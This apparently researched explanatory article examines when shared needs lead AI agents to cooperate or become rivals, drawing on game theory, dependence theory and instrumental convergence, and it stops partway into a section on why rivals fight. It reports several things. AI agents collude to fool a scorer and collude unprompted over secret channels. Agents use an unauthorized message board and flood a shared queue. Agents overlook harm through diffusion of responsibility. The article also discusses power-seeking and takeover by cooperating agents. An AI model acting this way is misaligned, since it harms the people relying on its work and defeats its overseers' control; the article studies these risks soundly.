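# Whether shared task needs lead AI agents to cooperate with each other and with people

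## Common goals, separate goals and what counts as cooperation

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a multi-step task set by a person or another program, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Companies and laboratories now often run many agents side by side, and agents with similar tasks tend to need the same things, such as a piece of information, time on a machine, or a result they all depend on. Sometimes they help each other get these things. At other times they get in each other's way, leave the work to someone else, or fail to coordinate even though all of them would gain from it. Biologists and social scientists have long studied when living things cooperate, and the question now has practical importance for software too.

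Groups of cooperating AI agents have grown quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematics problem within days, according to *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* in the newsletter Understanding AI. Two months earlier, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off test environments) had used an unauthorized message board, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Such groups consist mostly of copies of one model, because a developer can spread the high cost of training it over millions of running copies. OpenAI has also begun to train models for teamwork. Its researcher Noam Brown told interviewers that the company sometimes trains models among other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to reach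 objectives together. When such agents cooperate, the cause may therefore be their shared need, their being copies of one model, or their training.

### What "needing the same thing" can mean

Suppose a software company starts four agents on the same morning, all copies of one model.

Agents have a common goal when they all value the same outcome, whichever of them brings it about. For example, agents that each write one part of a program have a common goal if all that counts is whether the finished program works. Here, an agent "values" an outcome if its choices tend towards that outcome, whether or not the agent has feelings about it.

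Suppose instead that each agent repairs a different program, and a scorer (the program that decides whether an agent has passed its task) judges each repair separately. The agents then have parallel goals, because each aims to pass with its own repair and no agent's pass counts for any other. All four programs may still rely on the same badly documented library, so every agent has to find out how the library behaves. An agent that finds out loses nothing by telling the others, because it keeps the information, but it gains only if they have something to tell it in return.

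Or the four agents may have to run their tests on one machine before a deadline. Machine time is a rival resource, which means that when one agent uses an hour, the others can't use it. In this case, similar tasks increase competition because the agents want the machine at about the same time.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a prize to distinguish symmetric goals from identical ones. Two agents have symmetric goals if each wants a prize that only one can win, and identical goals if they win the prize as a team or not at all. People rarely have identical goals in this sense, since even teammates who want to win the match may each want to score the deciding point. A developer can give several AI agents exactly the same goal, but giving them the same instruction does not guarantee this. Four copies of a model told to "get your repair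 to pass" have four different goals, because "your" refers to a different repair for each copy.

### Three payoff tables

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, represents these choices in tables. Two agents, A and B, each pick one of two actions without seeing the other's choice. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, and a higher number means a better outcome by that agent's own goal.

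In a pure coordination game, the agents only have to make matching choices. For example, agents A and B might write two parts of a program that pass times to each other. Either of two time units would work, as long as both agents use the same one.

| | B: seconds | B: milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| **A: seconds** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A: milliseconds** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The program can break even though neither agent has a reason to work against the other. The table has two equilibria (pairs of choices from which neither agent gains by switching alone), and the payoffs don't favour either one. A single message is enough to solve this, because if one agent announces "seconds", the other has good reason to believe it and use seconds too.

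The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. For the software agents, hunting the stag could mean writing half of a shared tool that handles the awkward library, and hunting a hare could mean working around the library alone.

| | B: stag | B: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A: hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

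In the stag hunt, both agents do best if both hunt stag, and both know it. But an agent that hunts stag alone gets nothing, while hare is certain. If A thinks that B will choose stag with probability *p*, A can expect 4*p* from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is the better choice only when *p* is above 3/4. Two agents that are each 70% sure the other will choose stag will both choose hare. Cooperation can therefore fail just because the agents lack confidence in each other, even when neither is tempted to cheat.

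In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent is also tempted to defect. If A and B share the test machine, each can cooperate by running only the tests it needs or defect by flooding the machine with jobs.

| | B: cooperate | B: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **A: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A: defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by flooding and 3 by holding back. If B floods, A gets 1 by flooding and 0 by holding back. Flooding is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both flood and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all would gain if all cooperated. Confidence in the other agent doesn't help, because A gains most from flooding when it is sure B will hold back. A bare promise doesn't help either, because each agent wants the other to believe its promise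 but then has a reason to break it.

Giving agents a common goal removes the temptation to defect, but they still have to coordinate their actions. If each agent values the sum of the two payoffs instead of its own, the sums in the prisoner's dilemma are 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one does and 2 when neither does, so cooperating is now better whatever the other agent chooses. In the stag hunt, the sums are 8 for two stags, 6 for two hares and 3 for a mismatch, so hunting hare is still the best response to an agent that hunts hare. An agent now needs only 3/8 confidence that the other will hunt stag, down from 3/4, to do the same, but two agents with less confidence than that will still both hunt hare. In the pure coordination game, the payoffs double and nothing else changes.

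### Cooperation, coordination and collusion

Researchers have studied systems of several interacting programs for decades, but the attempt to make cooperation itself a field of AI research began with Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020). They named the field in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They thought that machine learning had given too much attention to games such as chess, go and two-player poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and cooperation is impossible. By a rough keyword count, 10–15% of the citations that machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers made to multi-agent work went to games of pure conflict, against 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent research. If games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes, there are 144 with two players and two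 actions, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. This count doesn't show how often each game arises in practice, though Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is rare there too. The agents on the shared test machine, for example, compete for time on it but have a common interest in not clogging it, because both lose if they do.

Dafoe and colleagues define cooperation as agents finding ways to improve their joint welfare. Agents cooperate when they act so that others, or the group, do better than if each agent pursued only its own result. For example, an agent cooperates when it holds back on the test machine or tells the others how the library works. Agents can cooperate without liking each other or having a common goal.

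Coordination means fitting actions together. It can fail when everyone wants the same thing, as in the example of seconds and milliseconds, and it can happen when nobody gains from it. The science journalist Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, described a test in which up to 1,000 agents chose between two meaningless options and came to agree, with no reward for agreeing. The agents formed a convention, but they did not cooperate, since none of them was better off. Agents reported to have "converged" or "acted as one" may or may not have helped each other.

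In the reverse case, agents could help at no loss to themselves but don't. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (Yadav et al., 2026) describes a setting in which each agent needs information that others hold, and sending it doesn't affect the sender's own payoff. Under identical conditions, some models reached about 80% of the best possible result and others stayed below 20%, in part because agents withheld information or sent it late. None of the three payoff tables predicts this. An agent that considers only its own payoff has no reason to help or to refuse, so its behaviour depends on its dispositions or on how it interprets its instructions. The agents in this study were instructed to maximise overall revenue, so giving agents a common goal in a prompt does not guarantee that they act on it.

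Collusion is cooperation that harms third parties or goes against the people responsible for the agents. In the running example, the agents might tell each other how to fool the scorer. This would help each agent pass, as any other help might, but the company would get four broken programs marked as repaired. Many definitions of collusion also require secrecy. Collusion is usually secret, but secrecy isn't central to it, since agents could do the same harm on a channel that people can read but don't.

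### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents by whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | Agents' goals | Is cooperation wanted? | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same, or nearly | Yes | The parts of one program don't fit together |
| Conflict | Different but overlapping | Yes | Everyone floods the test machine |
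| Collusion | Often competing, but they can also be the same | No | The agents help each other fool the scorer |

To illustrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on different driving rules. One learned to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and the other by moving left, as in India. Both had the goal of clearing the road, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The model is old, but newer agents that can talk to each other also have trouble coordinating. When researchers asked 50 agents to build a thriving civilisation in the video game Minecraft, four of them spent 11 minutes appointing one agent to apply a single piece of fertiliser, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*.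 This was more a demonstration than an experiment, but it suggests that talking can itself slow agents down.

Conflict has a wide meaning here and doesn't require fighting. It includes war and lawsuits, but also any case in which agents with partly different goals end up with a result that could have been better for some without being worse for others. In one example, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, and if many assistants do this, nobody can find a table. By this definition, the agents that withheld free information were also in conflict if each valued only its own result, even though none gained from another's loss.

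The standard example of collusion is a market, where buyers depend on sellers not cooperating. Hammond and colleagues cite research on petrol stations in Germany, which began to adopt price-setting algorithms in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed. Nobody has to intend this, because an algorithm that adjusts prices based on its profits can learn that high prices are profitable as long as the competitor keeps its own prices high.

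The sorting matters because Hammond and colleagues expect the failures to develop differently. They think miscoordination will tend to fade as models get better at communicating and at predicting each other, while conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent pursues a harmful incentive more effectively. The evidence on miscoordination is less reassuring. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had nine copies of one model, a manager and eight programmers, write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs under $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than the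 share a single agent's program caught. With the older Opus 4.1, the gap was about 5 points. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models, so the results show no clear trend with capability.

A program that treats fewer patients also saves money, so the team in the sepsis result had ended up with a different balance between two stated goals, which is not miscoordination in the strict sense. But nobody in the team seems to have chosen that balance. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and when they did see harm, they more often treated it as outside their part of the work. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders. A common goal does nothing to prevent this failure and may even make it more likely, since each agent can assume that another will take care of the whole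 system.

### The same ability, for and against people

Useful cooperation and collusion rely on the same skills. Dafoe and colleagues list understanding what others will do, communicating, making commitments that others can rely on, and building institutions (rules that a group keeps). Agents need these skills equally to share what they learn about a library and to share a trick against the scorer. Schools forbid students from passing each other answers during an exam because it is effective cooperation.

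Dafoe and colleagues argue that large and widely spread gains in cooperative ability tend to do more good than harm. They give three reasons. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is only a possible side effect. Gains in the ability to threaten and deceive partly cancel out when everyone makes them. And in both biology and history, larger cooperative structures have tended to win out over smaller, parasitic ones. They offer this as a hypothesis, and it depends heavily on the gains being widely spread. If a group of agents gets better at working together and the people who supervise it do not, those people are the outsiders, and the argument gives little reason to expect that they will be spared harm.

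Agents that can cooperate may also collude against the people or the group they work for. *Colosseum* (2026) is a framework for auditing teams of agents in which some members may pursue an aim of their own. It measures collusion by how far the team's result falls below the best it could have achieved by working together. When given a secret channel, most of the models tended to collude without being prompted to. But agents often planned in their messages to collude and then didn't act on the plan. Auditing only the messages will therefore overstate collusion, while auditing only the results will miss failed attempts.

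The largest harm people fear from such cooperation is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human affairs and people cannot take it back. A single system might do this alone, but many agents could do it only if they worked together against the people responsible for them.

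## How needing the same thing can make helping pay

A self-interested agent can still have good reason to help another agent if it needs something the other can do. Castelfranchi, Cesta and Miceli (1993), in *Foundations for interaction*, argued that any account of how independent agents interact has to start from such needs. Their approach, which they called dependence theory, is meant to predict when agents will help each other without goodwill.

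### Who needs whom

*Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2022) describes agent A as dependent on agent B for a task when A lacks the power to do it and B has that power. Power here means the actions, plans and resources that make success likely. A also depends on B if A could do the task alone but relying on B would be more convenient.

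Dependence often runs both ways. Suppose one agent can read the source code of the badly documented library but can't run it, and another can run it but can't read it. If both want the same program to work, they are mutually dependent, meaning they need each other for the same goal. If they are repairing different programs, they are reciprocally dependent, because each needs the other for a goal of its own. According to the theory, mutual dependence should lead to cooperation and reciprocal dependence to exchange. In an exchange, each agent helps only to get help back, so an agent that has already been helped has a reason not to help in return. Falcone and Castelfranchi think mutually dependent agents don't have this reason, because an agent that fails its partner also fails to reach its own goal.

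This is true only if the goal is worth the effort to each agent and nobody else can supply the missing part. If a third agent can also run the library, the second agent may leave the work to the third and still get a working program.

In an exchange, two agents can need each other and still not cooperate. Grossi and Turrini's *Dependence in Games and Dependence Games* defines dependence in terms of game theory. One player depends on another for an outcome if that outcome requires the other to do what is best for the first. The two agents that share a test machine in the prisoner's dilemma depend on each other in this sense, since each needs the other to hold back, yet each still gains by flooding the machine. The paper illustrates a way out with a story about two horsemen. A stranger offers $100 to the owner of the slower horse, so both men ride as slowly as they can and the race never ends.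 A second stranger then tells them to switch horses. Now each man wants to ride fast, because he is riding his rival's horse and wants his own to come in last. The two agents could do something similar if each set the number of jobs the other may run. Each would set a low number, and both would be better off. But they would first have to agree to the swap and be unable to undo it.

Sichman, Conte and colleagues (1994), in *A Social Reasoning Mechanism Based On Dependence Networks*, turned the theory into a procedure that a program can follow. Each agent keeps a list of what every agent wants, can do, controls and plans, and uses it to work out who needs whom. Sichman (1998), in *DEPINT*, gives the example of a laboratory with five researchers. One wants to write a paper on multi-agent systems but can't typeset it in LaTeX. Three colleagues can, but two of them, specialists in telecommunications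 and in signal processing, don't want the paper and need nothing else that he can do. The third, a young researcher, wants the same paper but has no plan for writing it. Sichman's rule is to prefer a partner who needs you for the same goal, since you then don't have to worry about returning the favour, so the author should ask the young researcher. The two specialists each have to review a paper in the other's field, and the theory predicts that they will trade reviews.

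Agents act on their beliefs about who depends on whom, and those beliefs may be wrong. Sichman and Demazeau (1995), in *Exploiting Social Reasoning to Deal with Agency Level Inconsistency*, examined what happens when two agents have conflicting information about each other. In one case, A needs B but doesn't know that B has the ability it lacks, while B can reach its own goal alone. A doesn't ask for help and B has no reason to make contact, so they may never discover that B could have helped. If B also needs A, B may contact A for its own reasons, which can reveal the mistake. AI agents in separate sandboxes could miss chances to help each other in the same way, because they may not know that other agents exist, let alone that those agents are struggling with the same library.

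### From noticing a need to acting together

Agents that know they need each other still have to organise the work. Wooldridge and Jennings (1999), in *The Cooperative Problem-Solving Process*, divide this into four stages. They don't assume that agents are inclined to help, so cooperation can fail at any stage.

Cooperation starts with recognition, when an agent has a goal and believes that some group could achieve it. The agent also either believes that it can't reach the goal alone or prefers not to, perhaps because joint work would be faster. This stage fails if the agent overestimates its own ability or doesn't know that others could help. In the formal model, the agent must know which group could help, so it can't post an open request and wait for an answer. Wooldridge and Jennings admit that this requirement may be too strict. They mention the older Contract Net protocol, in which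 an agent announces a task to everyone and chooses among those who offer to do it.

The agent then tries to form a team, but it can only ask, and the others may refuse. If it succeeds, the members all believe they can achieve the goal together, and each commits to it for as long as the first agent still wants it. They have not yet agreed on a plan. Wooldridge and Jennings leave open why others would agree, since they hold that the reasons vary by setting. According to dependence theory, one reason is that the others may need the same result.

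Next, the team has to form a plan. Members propose plans, argue for the ones they prefer and object to the others. They may never agree, even with a common goal, because different plans may give most of the tedious work to different agents.

In the last stage, the team carries out the plan. Events may make the plan impossible, or a member may drop out. To limit the damage, Wooldridge and Jennings say that a member that comes to believe the goal has been reached, can't be reached or no longer has a purpose must try to make sure the whole team knows. If an agent works out how the library behaves and moves on to its next task without telling the others, they will keep trying to work it out.

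If each stage succeeded 80% of the time, all four would succeed in about 41% of attempts, although agents can go back to an earlier stage and try again. The model also makes the optimistic assumption that agents are honest about their goals. It requires mutual belief, which means everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Wooldridge and Jennings acknowledge that no real system can achieve this if messages may get lost.

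It can be hard to tell from the outside whether agents have gone through these stages. Wooldridge and Jennings use the example of people in a park who run to the same tree when it starts to rain. Each of them only wants to stay dry. If they were dancers and the choreography had them meet at the tree, they would make the same movements as part of a joint action. Similarly, several agents that start testing the same library may be working as a team, or they may have parallel goals and the same problem.

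### A stake in another's success

Dependence theory describes who needs whom, but not how much help the need justifies. In 2005 the biologist Gilbert Roberts proposed a simple condition for when helping benefits the helper. An agent has a stake *s* in another's success if it gains *s* for every 1 the other gains. If the helper loses *c* by helping and the other gains *b*, the helper gets *sb* back through its stake, so it gains overall when *sb* > *c*. With a stake of 0.5, an agent should help whenever the other would gain more than twice what the helper loses.

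Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, including Roberts, describe this in *Cooperating to show that you care* (2021) as a more general form of Hamilton's rule, which says that natural selection favours helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related. Relatives have a stake in each other through their genes, but a stake can also come from living in a group that is safer when it is larger, or from having a neighbour who watches for predators. The helper doesn't need a favour in return, and the one helped may not know about the help. Stakes can be unequal, as when a weak hunter needs a strong one far more than the reverse. They change over time, and they can be negative, so that one party gains when the other does badly.

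An AI agent's stake in another agent depends on its goal rather than on survival or reproduction. It may need the other agent's work, or its training or instructions may lead it to value the other's result directly. Two agents that need each other to finish a repair have a stake in each other only until the repair is done, while a model trained to value other agents' success may keep doing so after it no longer needs them. The same applies to an agent's stake in people. *Reciprocity creates a stake in one's partner* (Barclay, 2020) uses mathematical models to show that past dealings can also create a stake. Someone who benefits from a partner's favours has an interest in the partner's wellbeing, and so has a reason to help even when nobody will know who helped.

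In their interdependence hypothesis (2012), the psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues explained human cooperation mainly by people's need for each other. They proposed that early humans came to rely on finding food together, so each person had to care whether partners were well and willing to work with them. Later, as groups grew and competed with each other, this concern widened to the whole group. An experiment by Hamann and colleagues (2011) gives some support to the first step. Pairs of three-year-olds received four rewards, three for one child and one for the other. The child with three gave one up, making the split equal, more often when the two had pulled ropes together to bring the rewards within reach than when the rewards had come without joint work. Chimpanzees in a similar test shared little, and working together made no clear difference.

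One objection is that three-year-olds have already spent years with adults who encourage sharing, while the chimpanzees lived in captivity, so the difference between them may partly reflect upbringing as well as evolution. Another objection is that a stake in another's success may be too weak to produce much help by itself. In the computer model of *Social bond dynamics and the evolution of helping*, interdependence should be strongest in groups of two and weaker in larger ones. Substantial helping evolved in pairs when individuals could return help, but very little evolved when they could not. Yet in one typical case, a little more help would have benefited the recipient about eight times as much as it set back the helper. This is only one model of survival, and AI agents did not evolve in this way, but the result is a reason not to assume that agents will help each other just because they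 would benefit from each other's success.

### Searching for a finding and passing it on

Suppose *N* agents each place value *v* on the same general finding, such as an explanation of how the library behaves. Any agent can do a search that uses resources worth *c* and raises the group's chance of getting the finding by *d*. An agent that gets the finding shares it with everyone. An agent searches for its own benefit only if *dv* > *c*. The group gains if *Ndv* > *c*, because all *N* agents can use the finding.

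Suppose *v* is 100, *d* is 0.01, *c* is 5 and *N* is 100. An agent that searches can expect to gain only 0.01 × 100 = 1 for itself, less than the cost of 5, but the group can expect to gain 100, or 20 times the cost. If all agents consider only themselves, nobody searches and everyone goes without the finding.

A small stake is enough to change this. One search gives the other 99 agents a total expected gain of 99. If the searcher has a stake *s* in each of them, the search is worth 1 + 99*s* to it, which is more than 5 when *s* is above 4/99, or about 4%. This is Roberts's condition with a benefit of 99 to others and a net loss of 4 to the searcher, after counting its own expected gain. Agents with a fully shared goal would have a stake of 100% in each other, so agents need far less than that to start searching.

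Larger groups make searching easier to justify, but only if each agent's stake in each other agent stays the same as the group grows. In a group of ten, the same search would require a stake of 4/9, or about 44%, in each of the others. But if an agent divides a total stake of 100% equally among 99 others, its stake in each is about 1%. A search is then worth only 2 to it, so it won't search. Stakes may well shrink in this way if they come from needing particular partners, but they don't have to if they come from training.

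The example also assumes that every search adds the same amount to the group's chance of success. In practice, each additional search adds less, because the agents already searching may find the answer anyway. Suppose each search independently has a 1% chance of success. When 99 agents are already searching, one more adds only about 0.37 percentage points, so the last agent needs a stake of almost 13% to join in. If all 100 agents have a stake of 5%, about 18 will search and the rest will free-ride on them, which gives the group a 16–17% chance of the finding. If all 100 searched, the chance would be about 63%, with an expected benefit of about 6,300 for a total cost of 500.

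An agent needs a far smaller stake in the others to justify passing on a finding it already has than to justify a search. Suppose the sender gives up 0.1 to write a message to the group, and the other 99 agents gain 9,900 from it in total. The sender then needs a stake of only 0.1/9,900, or about 0.001%, in each of them. Even if it gave up 5, as much as for a search, a stake of 0.05% would be enough. The main reason for the difference is that a search has only a 1% chance of producing the finding, while a message is certain to deliver it. Writing the message is also less work.

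Agents with a slight stake in each other's success are therefore likely to share what they know freely but to be much less willing to do research for the group. An agent that expects others to share can also put off its own search and wait for someone else's result. Passing on a wrong finding takes as little effort as passing on a right one, so agents that receive a finding still have to decide whether to check it.

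When an agent loses nothing by sending information, as in *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, it has reason to share if it gains even slightly from the recipient's success, and reason to stay silent if it loses even slightly from that success.

### How much trust joint work needs

An agent can search or send a message on its own, but some work is useless unless several agents do their part, as in the stag hunt. With the payoffs used earlier, 4 for joint work and 3 for working alone, joint work is the better choice only if an agent is more than 75% sure that its one partner will do its part.

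Now suppose an agent needs all ten of its partners to join in building the shared tool. If each joins with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all ten join is *p*¹⁰. The agent should join only if *p*¹⁰ is above 0.75, which means *p* must be above about 97%. If each partner is only 90% likely to join, all ten will join just 35% of the time, so the agent should not join.

Falcone and Castelfranchi call this AND-dependence, since the agent needs all its partners. In OR-dependence, any one of them is enough. The table shows how sure the agent has to be of each partner in the two cases to have a 75% chance of success overall.

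| Number of partners | If all must help | If one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 87% | 50% |
| 5 | 94% | 24% |
| 10 | 97% | 13% |
| 99 | 99.7% | 1.4% |

Having more partners makes joint work harder to start if all of them are needed, and easier if any one of them can help. But when any one of them can help, each also has a reason to leave the work to someone else, so each agent may become less likely to help as the group grows.

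Agents can reduce the trust they need by designing the work so that it doesn't require every partner. If the tool needs any eight of the ten partners, and each is 90% reliable, enough of them will join about 93% of the time, and joining is clearly worthwhile. A larger reward also reduces the trust needed. If the finished tool were worth 8 to each agent instead of 4, even a plan that needs all ten partners would require only about 91% confidence in each. The calculation also changes if the partners' choices are linked. If all ten always make the same choice, they are in effect one partner, and 75% confidence is enough again.

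Agents also need some evidence that the others will join. Barclay and colleagues argue that help can provide it when helping requires a sacrifice. Among the Martu, Aboriginal hunters in Australia's Western Desert, women who hunt well give away a larger share of their catch than less skilled hunters do, and often take home little. They don't get more meat in return, but generous hunters tend to find generous hunting partners. In Barclay and colleagues' mathematical model, help can reveal how much the helper values the other party, because the sacrifice is worthwhile only for a helper with a large enough stake. This works in stag hunts as well as in prisoner's dilemmas.

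Help that takes little effort is weak evidence that an agent will help when more effort is needed. An agent that passes on a finding with almost no effort may have a stake of only 0.001% in the others, which is far too little to make it search on their behalf. The others have better reason to count on agents that have done long searches for the group.

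## How needing the same thing can make agents rivals

Two agents can harm each other without ill will. If both need a limited resource, such as time on the same test machine, whatever one uses is unavailable to the other, so each does better when the other gets less. Agents can also need incompatible results on the same object, as when one has to rewrite a program in Rust and another has to rewrite it in Go. Buying another machine would end the conflict over machine time, but the conflict over the program would remain.

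### Too many requests for one queue

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

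Suppose ten agents need job slots on the same system, which picks at random among the requests it receives, so that an agent's share of the slots equals its share of the requests. If each agent sends one request a minute, each gets 10% of the slots. If one of them starts sending ten a minute, its share rises to 10/19, or about 53%, and each of the others drops to about 5%. The others can restore their share only by sending more requests too. Once all ten agents send ten requests a minute, each is back at 10%, but the system has ten times as many requests to handle. If handling requests takes up capacity that the system could have used for jobs, every agent ends up with less than it had at the start.

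This is the prisoner's dilemma from the shared test machine example, and no agent gains from the others' failure as such. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum where the agents could agree on rules for using the queue could help, depending on the agents' instructions and how inclined the model is to collaborate.

### Different goals, the same means

Agents with quite different tasks may need the same things, because some means are useful for almost any end. This idea is called instrumental convergence. For example, an agent that repairs software and one that forecasts the weather can both use more computing time. In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would have reason to keep themselves running, keep their goals unchanged and gather resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012, in a passage quoted in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), that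 some things would make an agent more likely to reach its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned the argument into a mathematical model that divides the world into regions. At each step an agent chooses an action in every region, and some actions require certain resources. The agent gives a value to the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it gives that region the same value whatever happens there.

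Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that an agent often won't leave such a region alone. Let *u* be the best total the agent can reach without using anything from the region. Suppose it can take resources from the region and recover whatever it used to get them, as solar panels eventually return the energy that went into making them. Suppose also that the resources it takes would let it reach a total above *u* elsewhere. Any plan that takes nothing from the region yields at most *u*, so every best plan takes something.

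An agent that cares a little about the region, so that its values for the region's best and worst states differ by Δ, will still take the resources whenever they let it reach more than *u* + Δ elsewhere. Suppose an agent's own repair is worth 100 to it, or 110 with an extra hour of machine time that the company has reserved for another agent. If it values the other agent's success at 4, it takes the hour, since 110 is more than 104. If the other agent values that success at 100, the first agent's stake in it is 4%, which is thousands of times the stake that justified sending a message in the earlier example of a shared finding. Agents could therefore share information generously and still take each other's machine time.

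Others may also lose out when the agent cares a great deal about a region, because it may want something there that nobody else wants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world made of bits, each set to 0 or 1. The agent can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip one. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. In a region it is indifferent to, it destroys all the bits or all but one, provided there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere. In a region it cares about, it sets bits to 1 or destroys them, leaving at most one 0. Anyone who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would lose it in either kind of region.

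One reply to Omohundro and Bostrom is that intelligent agents will tend to cooperate and trade, because doing so is also useful for almost any goal. In the model, an agent trades only while trading brings in more than taking by force or other means, so cooperation depends on the balance of power. An agent that can't lock others out of a machine has reason to negotiate over it, but may lose that reason when it gains administrator rights.

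The model is less informative about what happens when several such agents meet. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it can include other agents only if the main agent has some general way to predict the effects of its actions in the regions where those agents are. The model also assumes that the agent always finds the best plan, which no real agent does.

Philosophers have also questioned how much instrumental convergence explains. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asked what rational agents would choose if their desires were picked at random, and found some biases, such as one towards choices that leave less to chance. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little unless an agent can gain near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and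 power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of the thesis, including the mathematical theorems, don't establish the strong version needed for arguments about existential risk from AI. A much weaker condition is enough for rivalry over a test machine, which is that machine time is useful for most of the tasks of the agents on it.

### Measuring rivalry in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, put two agents into one small world and measured how far one agent's advantage was the other's disadvantage. They built on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. To measure an agent's power in a situation, they gave it many random goals, one after another, and calculated how well it would do on average from there. As a formula, the power of an agent in situation *s* is

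power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the agent's reward in situation *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the total reward it can expect from then on, including *R*(*s*). Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step. Rewards in the experiment ran from 0 to 1, so a power of 0.68 means the agent can expect a reward of about 0.68 per step, whatever its goal turns out to be.

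The world was a maze with 31 cells. One agent stood for a human and the other for a powerful AI, and each of the 961 combinations of their positions was a separate situation. Harris and Suo drew each agent's rewards independently, so knowing one agent's goal gave no information about the other's. The human agent learned its behaviour first, while the AI agent moved at random. Harris and Suo then froze the human agent's behaviour and let the AI agent learn the best response to it, to represent an AI that learns far faster than people do.

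Although the goals were unrelated, situations that gave one agent more power tended to give the other less. For example, with the human agent in the same place, its power was 0.680 when the AI agent was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI agent was at a junction and had more ways to go. The table shows the correlation between the two agents' power across all situations, where −1 would mean perfectly opposed interests and 0 no relation. Harris and Suo tested short-sighted agents, for which each step counted a tenth as much as the one before, and far-sighted agents, for which it counted 99% as much.

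| | Agents can pass through each other | Agents can block each other |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted (γ = 0.1)** | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| **Far-sighted (γ = 0.99)** | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Being able to block each other made short-sighted agents slightly less opposed. Each loses options when the other stands next to it, so they share an interest in keeping apart. Far-sighted agents became more opposed, because the AI agent could now trap the human agent in a dead end. The AI agent had the most power when it was close enough to do this. When Harris and Suo raised γ step by step, signs of the trapping option appeared fairly abruptly above about 0.9.

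The agents can walk through each other, but they are still rivals because each agent's reward depends on both positions. When the AI agent moves, it changes the reward the human agent can get from every cell. The two agents are more like two people who want different things from the same program than like programmers on separate projects. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position and neither could block the other, they would have no reason for conflict. The experiment shows that unrelated goals lead to rivalry when they concern the same object, but not that they do so in general.

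Some overlap between agents' goals can remove the opposition between their power. In a smaller grid of nine cells, the same researchers mixed identical goals with independent ones. The agents' power stopped being opposed when the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2, and it was identical when their goals were identical. The 0.2 value depends strongly on how the goals are mixed, so it isn't a general threshold.

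Harris and Suo describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, and say that the AI agent's behaviour during the human agent's training affected the results fairly strongly. In their set-up, the human agent also can't adapt once the AI agent has learned, so it can't threaten, return a favour or offer a deal, as real rivals do.

### Why rivals fight when a deal would suit both

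Rivals have a reason to avoid fighting, because it uses up things that both want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states still go to war instead of agreeing in advance on something close to the likely result. His argument assumes only that the two sides are rational and that both lose something by fighting, so it also applies to two agents that need the same machine.

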